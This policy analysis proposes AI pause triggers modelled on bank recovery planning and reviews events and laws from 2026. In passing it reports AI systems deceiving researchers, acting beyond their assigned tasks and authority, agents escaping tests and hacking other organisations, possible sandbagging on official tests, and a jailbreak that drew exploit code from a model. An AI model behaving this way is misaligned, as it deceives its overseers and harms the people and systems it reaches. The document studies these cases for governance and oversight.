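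On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level for its upcoming model, Astra. It slowed the release and tightened security for testing, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* adds that the company paused some internal work while testing continued. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by 18 August the company was also rewriting the framework, and puts the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%.

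In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold and that it needed stronger safeguards. The company launched GPT-6 Astra later that month.

The threshold did affect OpenAI's actions. The company declared a breach even though its own rules then required a halt, which counts against the idea that firms will always hide a breach that would hurt them. But OpenAI could decide which safeguards were adequate, so it could expect to resume within weeks. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, had expected a pause of up to several years at their highest thresholds. A company is probably more willing to admit a breach if it can see how the halt will end, which supports Karnofsky's point about achievable goals.

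The partial pause was also milder than the words "halt further development" suggest. OpenAI chose which work on Astra to stop, although it could have stopped everything except safety testing when it first suspected a breach. A firmer trigger would specify in advance which activities must stop, which may continue, and whether a suspected breach is enough to start the halt.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

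Four weeks later OpenAI stopped another release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This time there was no sign that a published threshold required it to stop. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, though, it tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks.

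OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One concerned staying within the scope the user had authorized, and the other reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

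OpenAI had been open about testing for such behavior, and its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* mentioned alignment tests that could block a model even from internal use. But it does not appear to have published the score a model needed for release, and its 2025 framework had no threshold for honesty or for staying within a task. On the day it confirmed the decision, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), which says that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing the most advanced training runs. The company was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

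In bank recovery plan terms, OpenAI had indicators and took an action, but outsiders could not see the threshold. Jain's explanation suggests one possible rule, which is that OpenAI may not release a new model if it does worse than the last one. If the older model exceeded its authority in 4 of every 1,000 test tasks and the new one did so in 6, OpenAI would not release the new one. Such a rule is easy to publish and check, but it would also need a fixed limit, because a model could otherwise pass by being slightly better than a bad predecessor. A more capable agent can also do more damage each time it oversteps, so an equal rate may not mean equal risk.

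A published limit can still be lax. In its August 2025 framework, xAI accepted a model for release if it lied in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A model could therefore pass while lying in nearly half of the cases. By contrast, an unpublished limit at OpenAI stopped a commercially important model.

This case shows that a company can stop a release without a binding rule, even in a race. It is weaker evidence that companies would accept a long pause. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it still had a new model to sell, and it did not announce a general halt to training. Separately, after its agents breached Hugging Face that summer, OpenAI had stopped certain training runs for two weeks and held back some larger ones until 28 August.

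In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The same month, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it described its testing and monitoring from training to release and said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The new model may have been more honest and more careful about its limits than GPT-6.1, or OpenAI may have accepted a lower score. If the company had published the two scores and the required minimum in September, anyone could have checked which had happened.

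## The actions a breach can set off

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was fairly easy for OpenAI, which had launched another model that month. Stopping a training run or withdrawing a model that customers rely on takes more preparation. Selling a subsidiary or issuing shares also takes preparation, so banks work out the details before they need to act.

### What makes a recovery option credible

The OCC wanted a large bank's plan to contain a wide range of recovery options beyond business as usual, from suspending dividends to selling whole businesses. For each option, the bank had to estimate the benefit, the cost and the time it would take. It also had to identify who would carry out the option, what legal approvals it needed, and any obstacles, along with how to overcome each one.

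Some obstacles are easy to miss. Suppose the example bank plans to sell a small subsidiary that also runs the computer system the rest of the bank uses to record its trades. Unless the buyer agrees to keep running that system, the sale could cripple the bank. An AI developer would have a similar problem if it withdrew a model that its own security team used to watch for intruders.

A bank's plan could not rely on extraordinary government support, or depend solely on money from its parent company. Similarly, an AI developer's plan should not depend on its rivals pausing too, since they may refuse.

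The OCC also expected banks to test their options against at least two scenarios, one affecting only the bank and one affecting the whole market. Its handbook linked scenarios, triggers and options like this:

| Scenario | Possible triggers | Possible recovery options |
|---|---|---|
| A rogue trader causes large losses | Tier 1 capital below 6%; liquidity below the bank's own requirement | Issue new capital; sell nonstrategic businesses; lend less |
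| GDP falls sharply, unemployment rises and the housing market weakens | Short-term credit rating below A-3; non-performing loans above a set percentage; market capitalization below a limit for a certain period | Sell some strategic businesses; cut expenses; borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window, its regular lending facility for banks |

An option that works in one scenario may fail in the other. For example, buyers are easier to find after a fraud at one bank than in a recession, which is perhaps why the second row includes businesses the bank would rather keep.

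A reverse stress test starts with the damage, such as a bank that cannot pay its depositors, and works backward to events that could cause it, whereas an ordinary stress test starts with an event and estimates the damage. Managers don't have to estimate how likely these events are, so they cannot dismiss them as too improbable. The method also reveals dangerous combinations of events. The example bank's CET1 ratio would fall from 12% to about 6%, the limit of its capital requirements, if it wrote off €2 billion of company loans and lost €1.1 billion to fraud. Neither loss alone would take the ratio below 8%.

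An AI developer could start by imagining that criminals have a copy of its best model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Working backward, it might suppose that an intruder stole an engineer's password and copied the files slowly over a month. It can then ask which of its planned actions would have helped at each step, such as cutting the servers' outside connections, and which would not, such as postponing a product launch.

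### Six actions, from mild to severe

The table applies the OCC's questions to an AI developer. The speeds are rough estimates for a company that has prepared.

| Action | Speed | Main cost | Risk it reduces | How an outsider could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | Starts within a day; results take days to months | Staff and computing time | None directly, but it shows whether to do more | Repeat a sample of the tests |
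| Tighter access | Hours to remove users; weeks to build a better filter | Lost customers; blocked harmless requests | Misuse by customers | Try forbidden requests from ordinary accounts |
| Halt to some internal uses | Hours | Slower research and engineering | Harm that the model does inside the company | Inspect permissions and usage logs |
| Delayed release | Immediate | Lost sales and ground to competitors | Misuse by the public | Check that no released product contains the model |
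| Halt to training | Hours to days | Idle computers; a lost lead | Dangers of a more capable model | Inspect records of computing jobs |
| Withdrawal | Hours, if the company hosts the model | Disruption for customers | Misuse of a released model | Send the model a request |

A developer can restrict access to a model instead of delaying its release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter for biology questions so broad that it also blocked harmless ones. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. When the danger is harder to filter, a developer may have to withhold the model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which could find more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on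 the Next Generation of AI* recounts.

Halting internal use is quick but can greatly reduce staff output. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it (Quartz, 2026). If that is right, a complete ban would cut such a person's output by about three-quarters. Going back to the previous model, or barring only the newest one from working unsupervised, would reduce output much less. Outsiders would find a halt to internal use especially hard to verify, because the company keeps the logs and the public sees no change.

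*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which leading developers would pause together. A halt to training under this scheme would cover fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as well as large training runs. It would also cover similar models, because the same ability could appear in a near copy. The paper leaves open how similar a model has to be to be covered.

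They also note that a developer can make a halt cheaper by lining up other work for its computers and not promising release dates. Suppose a training run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. Leaving them idle for 30 days would waste $144 million. If the developer can use 80% of them to serve customers instead, the waste falls to about $29 million. But an inspector could then no longer verify the halt by checking whether the data center was drawing power, and would need records of what each chip was doing.

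Delayed releases raise a different verification problem. An auditor can confirm that a company released exactly the version of a model the auditor approved by comparing "hashes", short codes that change if any of the model's weights change. But comparing hashes can't confirm that a company has kept a dangerous model off the market, because a little extra training would change the hash. Alaga and Schuett therefore also suggest comparing two models' answers to a secret set of questions.

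Withdrawal works only while the company hosts the model on servers it controls. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall them. Alaga and Schuett therefore want developers who join their scheme not to publish the weights of their most capable models.

### Matching the action to the danger

A severe action can still be the wrong one, so the next table adds a fourth column to the OCC's format, listing an action that wouldn't address the problem.

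| Scenario | Possible indicator | Actions that could help | Action that would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers get past the model's filters | Successful jailbreaks for serious attacks | Tighter access; withdrawal if the company cannot fix the flaw | Halt to training |
| Thieves copy the weights | Unexplained transfers of data | Warn the authorities and likely targets; secure the other models | Withdrawal |
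| The company's own agents exceed their authority | Unauthorized actions in the logs | Halt to some internal uses; closer monitoring | Delayed release |
| The next model may be far more dangerous | Test scores during training, or a forecast | Halt to training | Tighter access to the current model |

The wrong action can make things worse. If a model is stolen, withdrawing it would take it away from companies that use it to find and fix flaws in their software, while the thieves would keep their copy. If the danger comes from the developer's own AI agents, delaying a release might encourage staff to use the model more within the company, since they cannot sell it yet.

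The distinction between trouble at one bank and trouble across the market also applies to AI. Withdrawing a model stops attacks that use a jailbreak that works only on that model, but if the jailbreak works on every leading model, attackers can switch to another, so withdrawing one achieves little unless other developers act too.

### Conditions for resuming

A pause needs a condition for ending as well as one for starting. In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing advanced AI, and that a meaningful pause would need rules on what triggers it, what lifts it and who oversees it (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026). Without such rules, a company could restart when the publicity fades, or a pause could continue after the danger has passed.

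The OCC considered a bank recovered when its financial strength was back to "a satisfactory condition", which did not have to be its condition before the crisis. The stress did not necessarily have to be over either. The bank's board and managers judged whether it had recovered, using current or projected figures.

Alaga and Schuett build a restart condition into their scheme, which has five steps:

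1. Developers or outside auditors test the most capable models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold.

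One proposal is to make the test for resuming stricter than the test for stopping, with harder and more varied tasks. Suppose a model that is still dangerous has a 20% chance of passing any one safety test by luck, and that the results are independent. If its developer may try five times, the chance of at least one pass is 67%. If the model has to pass three different tests on the first attempt, the chance is 0.8%.

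Alaga and Schuett, like the OCC, accept that someone will have to use judgment. The OCC left the decision to the bank, but they consider several possible decision-makers, including an industry body and a regulator. In the voluntary version they find particularly promising, several developers share an auditor, who makes the decision. Developers could resume after a pause only with the auditor's permission. This would prevent a company from declaring its own model safe, but it would also give one auditor power over billions of dollars of business, which developers may not accept.

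A bank that breaches its CET1 indicator can restore the ratio by raising new capital, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon will usually still have that ability after a pause. If its developer trains it to refuse requests for that help, its test score may fall only because the ability is harder to bring out. The condition for resuming should therefore depend mainly on measures of the safeguards, such as how well a filter performs when outsiders test it.

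Resuming can also be dangerous. If training methods improve threefold a year and researchers keep working on them during a six-month halt, the next training run will get about 1.7 times as much out of the same computing power. Alaga and Schuett warn that such improvements could cause a sudden jump in abilities. Developers could reduce this danger by restricting research during the halt, or by starting again with smaller runs and testing after each one.

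Companies could also abuse a shared pause. The leading company might declare a false alarm to hold back its rivals, or a company that is behind might declare one to catch up. Transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers would make this harder. According to Quartz, Anthropic has said that each developer would also need to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

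The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026, three days after their release. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, calls it the first time the government had used export controls to halt access to a widely used commercial AI model. The two models were versions of the same system, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to trusted organizations that defend computer networks.

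The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's chief executive reportedly raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June.

Accounts of the next day differ. According to an anonymous source in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026), officials called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull the models, but did not explain the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company's chief executive had refused. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, others trace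 the order to the company's earlier disputes with the government, or to its sharing of a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company.

The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Its other models stayed available.

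Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Government researchers tested the filter. On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. The department kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to a letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

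These events show that a company can withdraw a hosted model within hours, even if it has hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic acted under a legal order it disagreed with, so the events do not show that a company would withdraw a model by choice. They also provide little evidence about halting training or internal use, since the order left Anthropic's American staff free to use the models.

The government's milder option, restricting only foreign nationals, failed because Anthropic could not separate them from other users at short notice. A developer that wants an alternative to a complete shutdown has to build it beforehand, for instance by verifying which customers defend hospitals or power grids. It also has to keep its repair team working. Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The letter of 26 June, two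 weeks after the original order, exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5.

The financial cost appears to have been bearable. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% from the previous quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, or $127 million a day. Losing all of it for 19 days would have cost $2.4 billion, but the loss was probably far smaller because customers could use Anthropic's other models. FutureSearch estimated that lifting the order reversed half to three-quarters of the damage to the company's value in a pessimistic forecast.

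The order also hurt other people. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* quotes a group of security experts who wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". The benefit is doubtful. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including a much smaller one of its own, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If that is correct, attackers lost very little when Fable 5 became unavailable.

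No one had published a threshold for when a jailbreak would lead to a withdrawal, or the steps Anthropic would have to take to get its models back. S&P Global (2026) reports that other government agencies did not review the order, though the responsible official said that it didn't need a review. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said that withdrawing models over such narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

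Anthropic has since proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The scale would grade a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily people could find it. Developers and governments could attach a response to each grade in advance, such as a new filter within a week for a minor jailbreak and immediate withdrawal of the model for one that enables many severe attacks. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on added ability. An outside body, rather than the company whose model might be withdrawn, would have to confirm the grades.

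## How a pause trigger could be made binding in law

A scale for grading jailbreaks, with a response attached to each grade, would be binding only if a law or contract required developers to follow it. EU law requires banks to write recovery plans, requires supervisors to assess the plans, and sets penalties for banks that neglect them. AI developers in Europe now face looser versions of all three, and developers in the United States face parts of them. But neither the EU nor the United States has a law that sets a measured level of danger at which a developer must stop.

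### What binds a bank to its indicators

Under the BRRD, a supervisor has six months to assess a bank's recovery plan. If the supervisor finds serious gaps, the bank has two months to revise the plan, or three with permission. If the new version still falls short, the supervisor can order specific changes to the plan and eventually to the bank itself, such as making it take fewer risks. A bank that fails to draw up or update its plan faces a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover. Authorities can also fine the managers responsible up to €5 million and temporarily ban them from management posts.

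None of these rules forces a bank to respond to a breach. A law that copied them for AI would probably produce better plans and faster reports, but no developer would have to stop a training run. To require that, lawmakers would also have to borrow from prompt corrective action, the American rules for undercapitalized banks.

### Commitment 4 of the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives the details, and its Commitment 4 is the closest thing to a pause trigger in current European rules.

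Under Measure 4.1, a developer divides each major risk into tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's current abilities. For hacking, a developer might define one tier for models that help beginners, a second for models that match a professional, and a third for models that break into well-defended networks on their own. The developer must then explain how it uses the tiers and a safety margin to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

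Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have found its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards and reassess the model before proceeding. They must also keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. The same applies if a signatory can foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable.

This is stricter than the EBA guidelines. It also covers training and internal use, which most rules for AI products leave out. But the developer writes the tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company that must stop if it judges a risk unacceptable has a strong reason to judge it acceptable, which is the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic. Unlike a bank's supervisor, the European Commission's AI Office does not have to approve the thresholds.

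Another part of the Code could partly make up for this. Before releasing a model, the developer must send the AI Office a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer might write that its justification depends on a filter that blocks at least 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack. That condition is an indicator with a threshold, and the AI Office could later check it.

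The Code is voluntary, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) notes. A developer that does not sign it must show another adequate way of complying with the Act, and signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. Breaking the Code is therefore not itself an offence. But a developer that went ahead with a model after finding its risks unacceptable would struggle to argue that it had met its legal duty to reduce them.

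### What the AI Office can do since August 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission still prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue" with the developer, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If that fails, the AI Office can demand documents, test the model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that breaks the rules or ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

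However, the European Commission does not have to use these powers. Under *Article 93*, it "may request" such measures "where necessary and appropriate", so no test result obliges it to act. American bank supervisors had the same discretion before 1991, and GAO found that they had often been too lenient.

The powers may also cover little of a company's internal work, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The first major dispute is about this exemption. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In October the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other organizations.

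On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers had disputed in October that the Act covers such research, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could do little to enforce the Code's limits on training and internal use.

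The Act offers one way to create a binding trigger without a new law. A developer in formal talks with the AI Office can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies promise to change their behavior to end an investigation. A developer could promise, for example, to withdraw a model from the EU if an independent laboratory found that its filter blocked less than 99% of dangerous requests. The company would still choose what to offer, but it could no longer change the threshold on its own.

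The AI Office might welcome such an arrangement because it has few staff. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervise these models by 2030. A small office can check a preset condition more easily than it can build a new case against a large company each time.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that covers its capability thresholds and how it uses its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. No supervisor approves the framework, but the developer must follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

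The law therefore makes a developer's promise legally binding without deciding what the promise should be. A developer that commits in its framework to stop training at a certain test score violates the law if it continues. If the developer commits only to "strongly consider pausing", as Anthropic does in its voluntary policy, its legal duty is only to consider a pause.

Developers can also change a framework without permission, and they have 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and their reasons. A developer could weaken a threshold, let a model exceed the old one the next day, and tell the public nearly a month later. Because the law penalizes only broken promises, it also gives cautious developers a reason to make their promises vague.

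SB 53 is more useful against a company that hides a breach, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers. But the maximum fine of $1 million is small for a leading company, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

New York came closer to requiring a stop by law. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with lawmakers to replace this prohibition with duties similar to California's. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow a framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

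The act also creates an office to oversee AI developers within New York's Department of Financial Services, which has experience supervising the state's chartered banks and closed Signature Bank in 2023. The office does not have to approve developers' thresholds, however.

### Federal policy and the bills before Congress

These state laws have no federal equivalent. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models for up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has one in practice. The government already had enough power in June to force Anthropic to withdraw its models, even without a published threshold.

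By December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What sets it apart | Would a measured breach compel a stop? |
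|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | No. The regulator could block the model but would not have to |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | It could stop a release, because the developer needs permission. Training is another matter |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Only if the regulator used its power to set a limit |

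The MONITOR Act is the closest to prompt corrective action because developers need approval to release a model, so it stays off the market until officials decide. Under a law that only lets officials block a model, the release goes ahead if they don't act. But requiring approval for release would not have prevented the Medicare breach, since OpenAI's agent was internal.

The SAFE AI Act could apply to AI training, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In Anthropic's illustration, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, or 27-fold in 18 months. A limit based on the models that exist when the law passes could be far out of date by the time it took effect.

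### Controls that tighten automatically

Several researchers have proposed tying actions to measurements more closely than these laws do. Any such scheme has to deal with competitors that don't pause and companies that hide a breach.

Mehta's MEWRS has two layers. In the first, company staff, outside testers and government evaluators report dangerous abilities and security failures to a government coordinator. The coordinator passes each report to a specialist group for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or model theft. Each group has a plan prepared in advance, such as one for cutting a model's network access, so nobody has to work out during an emergency who should respond.

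The second layer sets how tightly a developer must control a model it runs internally, based on the three metrics described earlier. A model that could do more damage, or that follows its rules less reliably, gets fewer tools, more isolation, slower deployment and more audits. The basic level of control depends on recent averages, which makes it harder to game with one well-timed test. But the controls tighten immediately if a model crosses a pre-declared threshold on a test of dangerous abilities.

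MEWRS would also tighten requirements for all leading developers when AI progress speeds up. Mehta borrows this from a capital buffer that authorities raise when lending grows unusually fast relative to the economy. The tightening would not be automatic, because the coordinator could leave the requirements unchanged as long as it responded publicly to an index of progress and gave reasons. The EBA similarly requires banks to explain their inaction.

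Applying the same requirements to every company in a country partly answers the objection about competitors, because a careful company would not fall behind its domestic rivals. For foreign rivals, Mehta relies on shared standards that each country enforces itself, as with the Basel rules for banks. This may work among countries that want similar rules, but it does little about a country that refuses them.

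Mehta expects some developers to hide progress to avoid stricter controls, and suggests countering this with gradual steps, audits and penalties. Gradual steps should help because a company has less reason to hide a result that would lose it a few tools than one that would delay it by six months. But the scheme would start as a voluntary pilot, and the two American agencies that Mehta suggests as coordinator have no power to demand reports on AI incidents or enforce the rules. Meaningful audits and penalties would therefore need new legislation.

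A coordinator with that much information could also misuse it, for example by punishing a company out of political favor. Mehta therefore wants to limit the data the coordinator collects, allow appeals to the courts, and have the scheme expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it.

### Filing if-then plans with a public authority

Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" for emergencies that involve several institutions. A public authority would publish scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for them. A plan would state the threshold for acting, the action, and the money and staff set aside for it.

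The authority would then compare the plans. It might find that a developer expects its cloud provider to cut off a runaway agent within an hour, while the provider has nobody on duty at night with permission to do so. Bank recovery plans are less suited to finding such gaps between institutions because they are confidential and each covers only one banking group.

The registry's main strength is that it shows each developer what its competitors have promised. Mengesha cites experiments in which people must pool money to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. When the players do not know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among players who would prefer to cooperate, because each expects the others to give too little. AI developers are similarly uncertain about where the danger starts and what their rivals will do. A company that can read a rival's plan to halt at a given test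 score has less reason to assume that the rival will carry on.

A company may not follow the plan it files, so Mengesha suggests that companies post a bond and lose it if they fail to act when their declared trigger is met. For the halt described earlier, which would cost $10 billion, the bond would have to be $50 billion if outsiders had a 20% chance of discovering a hidden breach. If an independent tester caught 90% of breaches, about $11 billion would be enough. If the halt also cost only $1 billion, the bond could be $1.1 billion. Bonds are therefore realistic only with independent testing and fairly short halts.

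Mengesha expects companies to resist fixed triggers, which would take away managers' discretion and weaken the companies' position in negotiations with regulators and rivals. Publishing the plans may improve coordination even without a legal obligation, but it probably would not make a company carry out a plan that had become very expensive.

### Limiting computing power and the use of AI in research

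In 2026 over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research deliberately. A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for the United States:

1. **Temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their most capable models, for example by spending all their computing power on serving customers.
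2. **Computing quotas.** Companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
3. **Older models for research.** Companies may use AI in their own AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. **A cap on risk.** Outside assessors estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company must stay below a limit such as 1% a month.

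The publication rule in the second option is meant to discourage companies from using the safety quota to make their models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since many projects do both. But if a company has to publish the results, any improvements it makes under the quota would also help its competitors.

A limit of 1% a month is looser than it may sound, because three companies that each ran that risk would reach a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months. The AI Futures Project uses 40% as an example of the risk level the United States might achieve alone, compared with 75% at full speed. These figures are illustrative guesses, and experts would disagree about them far more than about a bank's capital.

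The first three options are better suited to automatic enforcement, because auditors can check how a company uses its chips or when a model finished training. The signal that would start them is harder to check. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive limits should begin by the time a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Auditors can't observe that choice unless a company faces it, so a legal trigger would need a measurable substitute, such as a model's score on a fixed set of engineering projects.

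The project answers the objection about competitors by arguing that a pause in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The government could lift the limits if China got close. The argument supports a temporary halt, but it depends on an estimate that nobody can check in advance and on better protection against theft.

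To catch companies that cheat, the project calls for auditors with the same access as employees, protection for whistleblowers and severe penalties. A developer might also train its model to do badly on the official tests. The project expects auditors to detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which may bring out the hidden ability, and by using AI to search the company's research records. The risk cap would be the easiest of the four to abuse, because companies can pressure the assessors, and a government can use a subjective estimate to punish a company it dislikes.

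### A pause that depends on the others

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if the other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it. This would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions.

A promise to pause only if the other leading companies do protects a careful company from being overtaken, but any one of those competitors can prevent the pause by refusing to join. Companies would also be strongly tempted to cheat, since one that secretly continues while the others pause may take the lead. Anthropic notes that training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos, and that the trust and inspection systems behind earlier arms control agreements took decades to build.

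The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that detecting a violation would not be enough, because nobody could force a powerful government to comply, and that an effective pause would require surveillance and control of computing worldwide. The objection about enforcement is strong against a permanent ban but weaker against a short pause, because the other participants could respond to a violation by resuming their own work. That threat might keep a country in the agreement if it preferred a shared pause to a race, but it would not deter a country that expected to win the race.

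For now, Anthropic's proposal for a coordinated pause is a plan for research and discussion. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported that there were no agreed thresholds, no way to confirm that rivals had stopped and no body with authority to call a pause. No other developer had signed up by then. OpenAI's later proposal for shared safety checks suggests that interest has grown.

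### One trigger under two regimes

A hypothetical trigger can show why it matters whether the law requires a developer to explain itself or to stop. Suppose an independent laboratory tests a model every two weeks during training. In each of the test's 200 secret tasks, the model tries to break into a well-defended test network without help. Experts have concluded that a model that succeeds in 60% of the tasks is too dangerous to develop further without stronger safeguards.

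The trigger has to be lower than 60% to leave time to react. The model's score rises by one point a week, so it can gain two points between tests and another point during the week it takes to stop training safely. With 200 tasks, chance can also shift the result by about seven points. The trigger is therefore 60 − 2 − 1 − 7, or 50%.

On 1 March 2027 the model scores 54%. Under the first regime, which follows the EBA guidelines, the company must inform its board and its regulator, decide what to do and explain the decision. Under the second, which follows prompt corrective action, the regulator must stop the training within a week. It must also bar the model's release and all internal use except safety work. The regulator may grant an exemption only if a second agency agrees, and the exemption expires after 90 days.

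| Date in 2027 | Decide and explain | Compelled halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The laboratory reports a score of 54% | The laboratory reports a score of 54% |
| 3 March | The regulator has the news, a day after the board | The regulator prepares the order |
| 8–9 March | The board continues training because a rival is about to release a model, and predicts that a new filter will block 99% of attack requests by 31 March | Training stops with the score at about 55% |
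| 22 March | The score reaches 57% | A second test, with 800 new tasks, confirms 55% |
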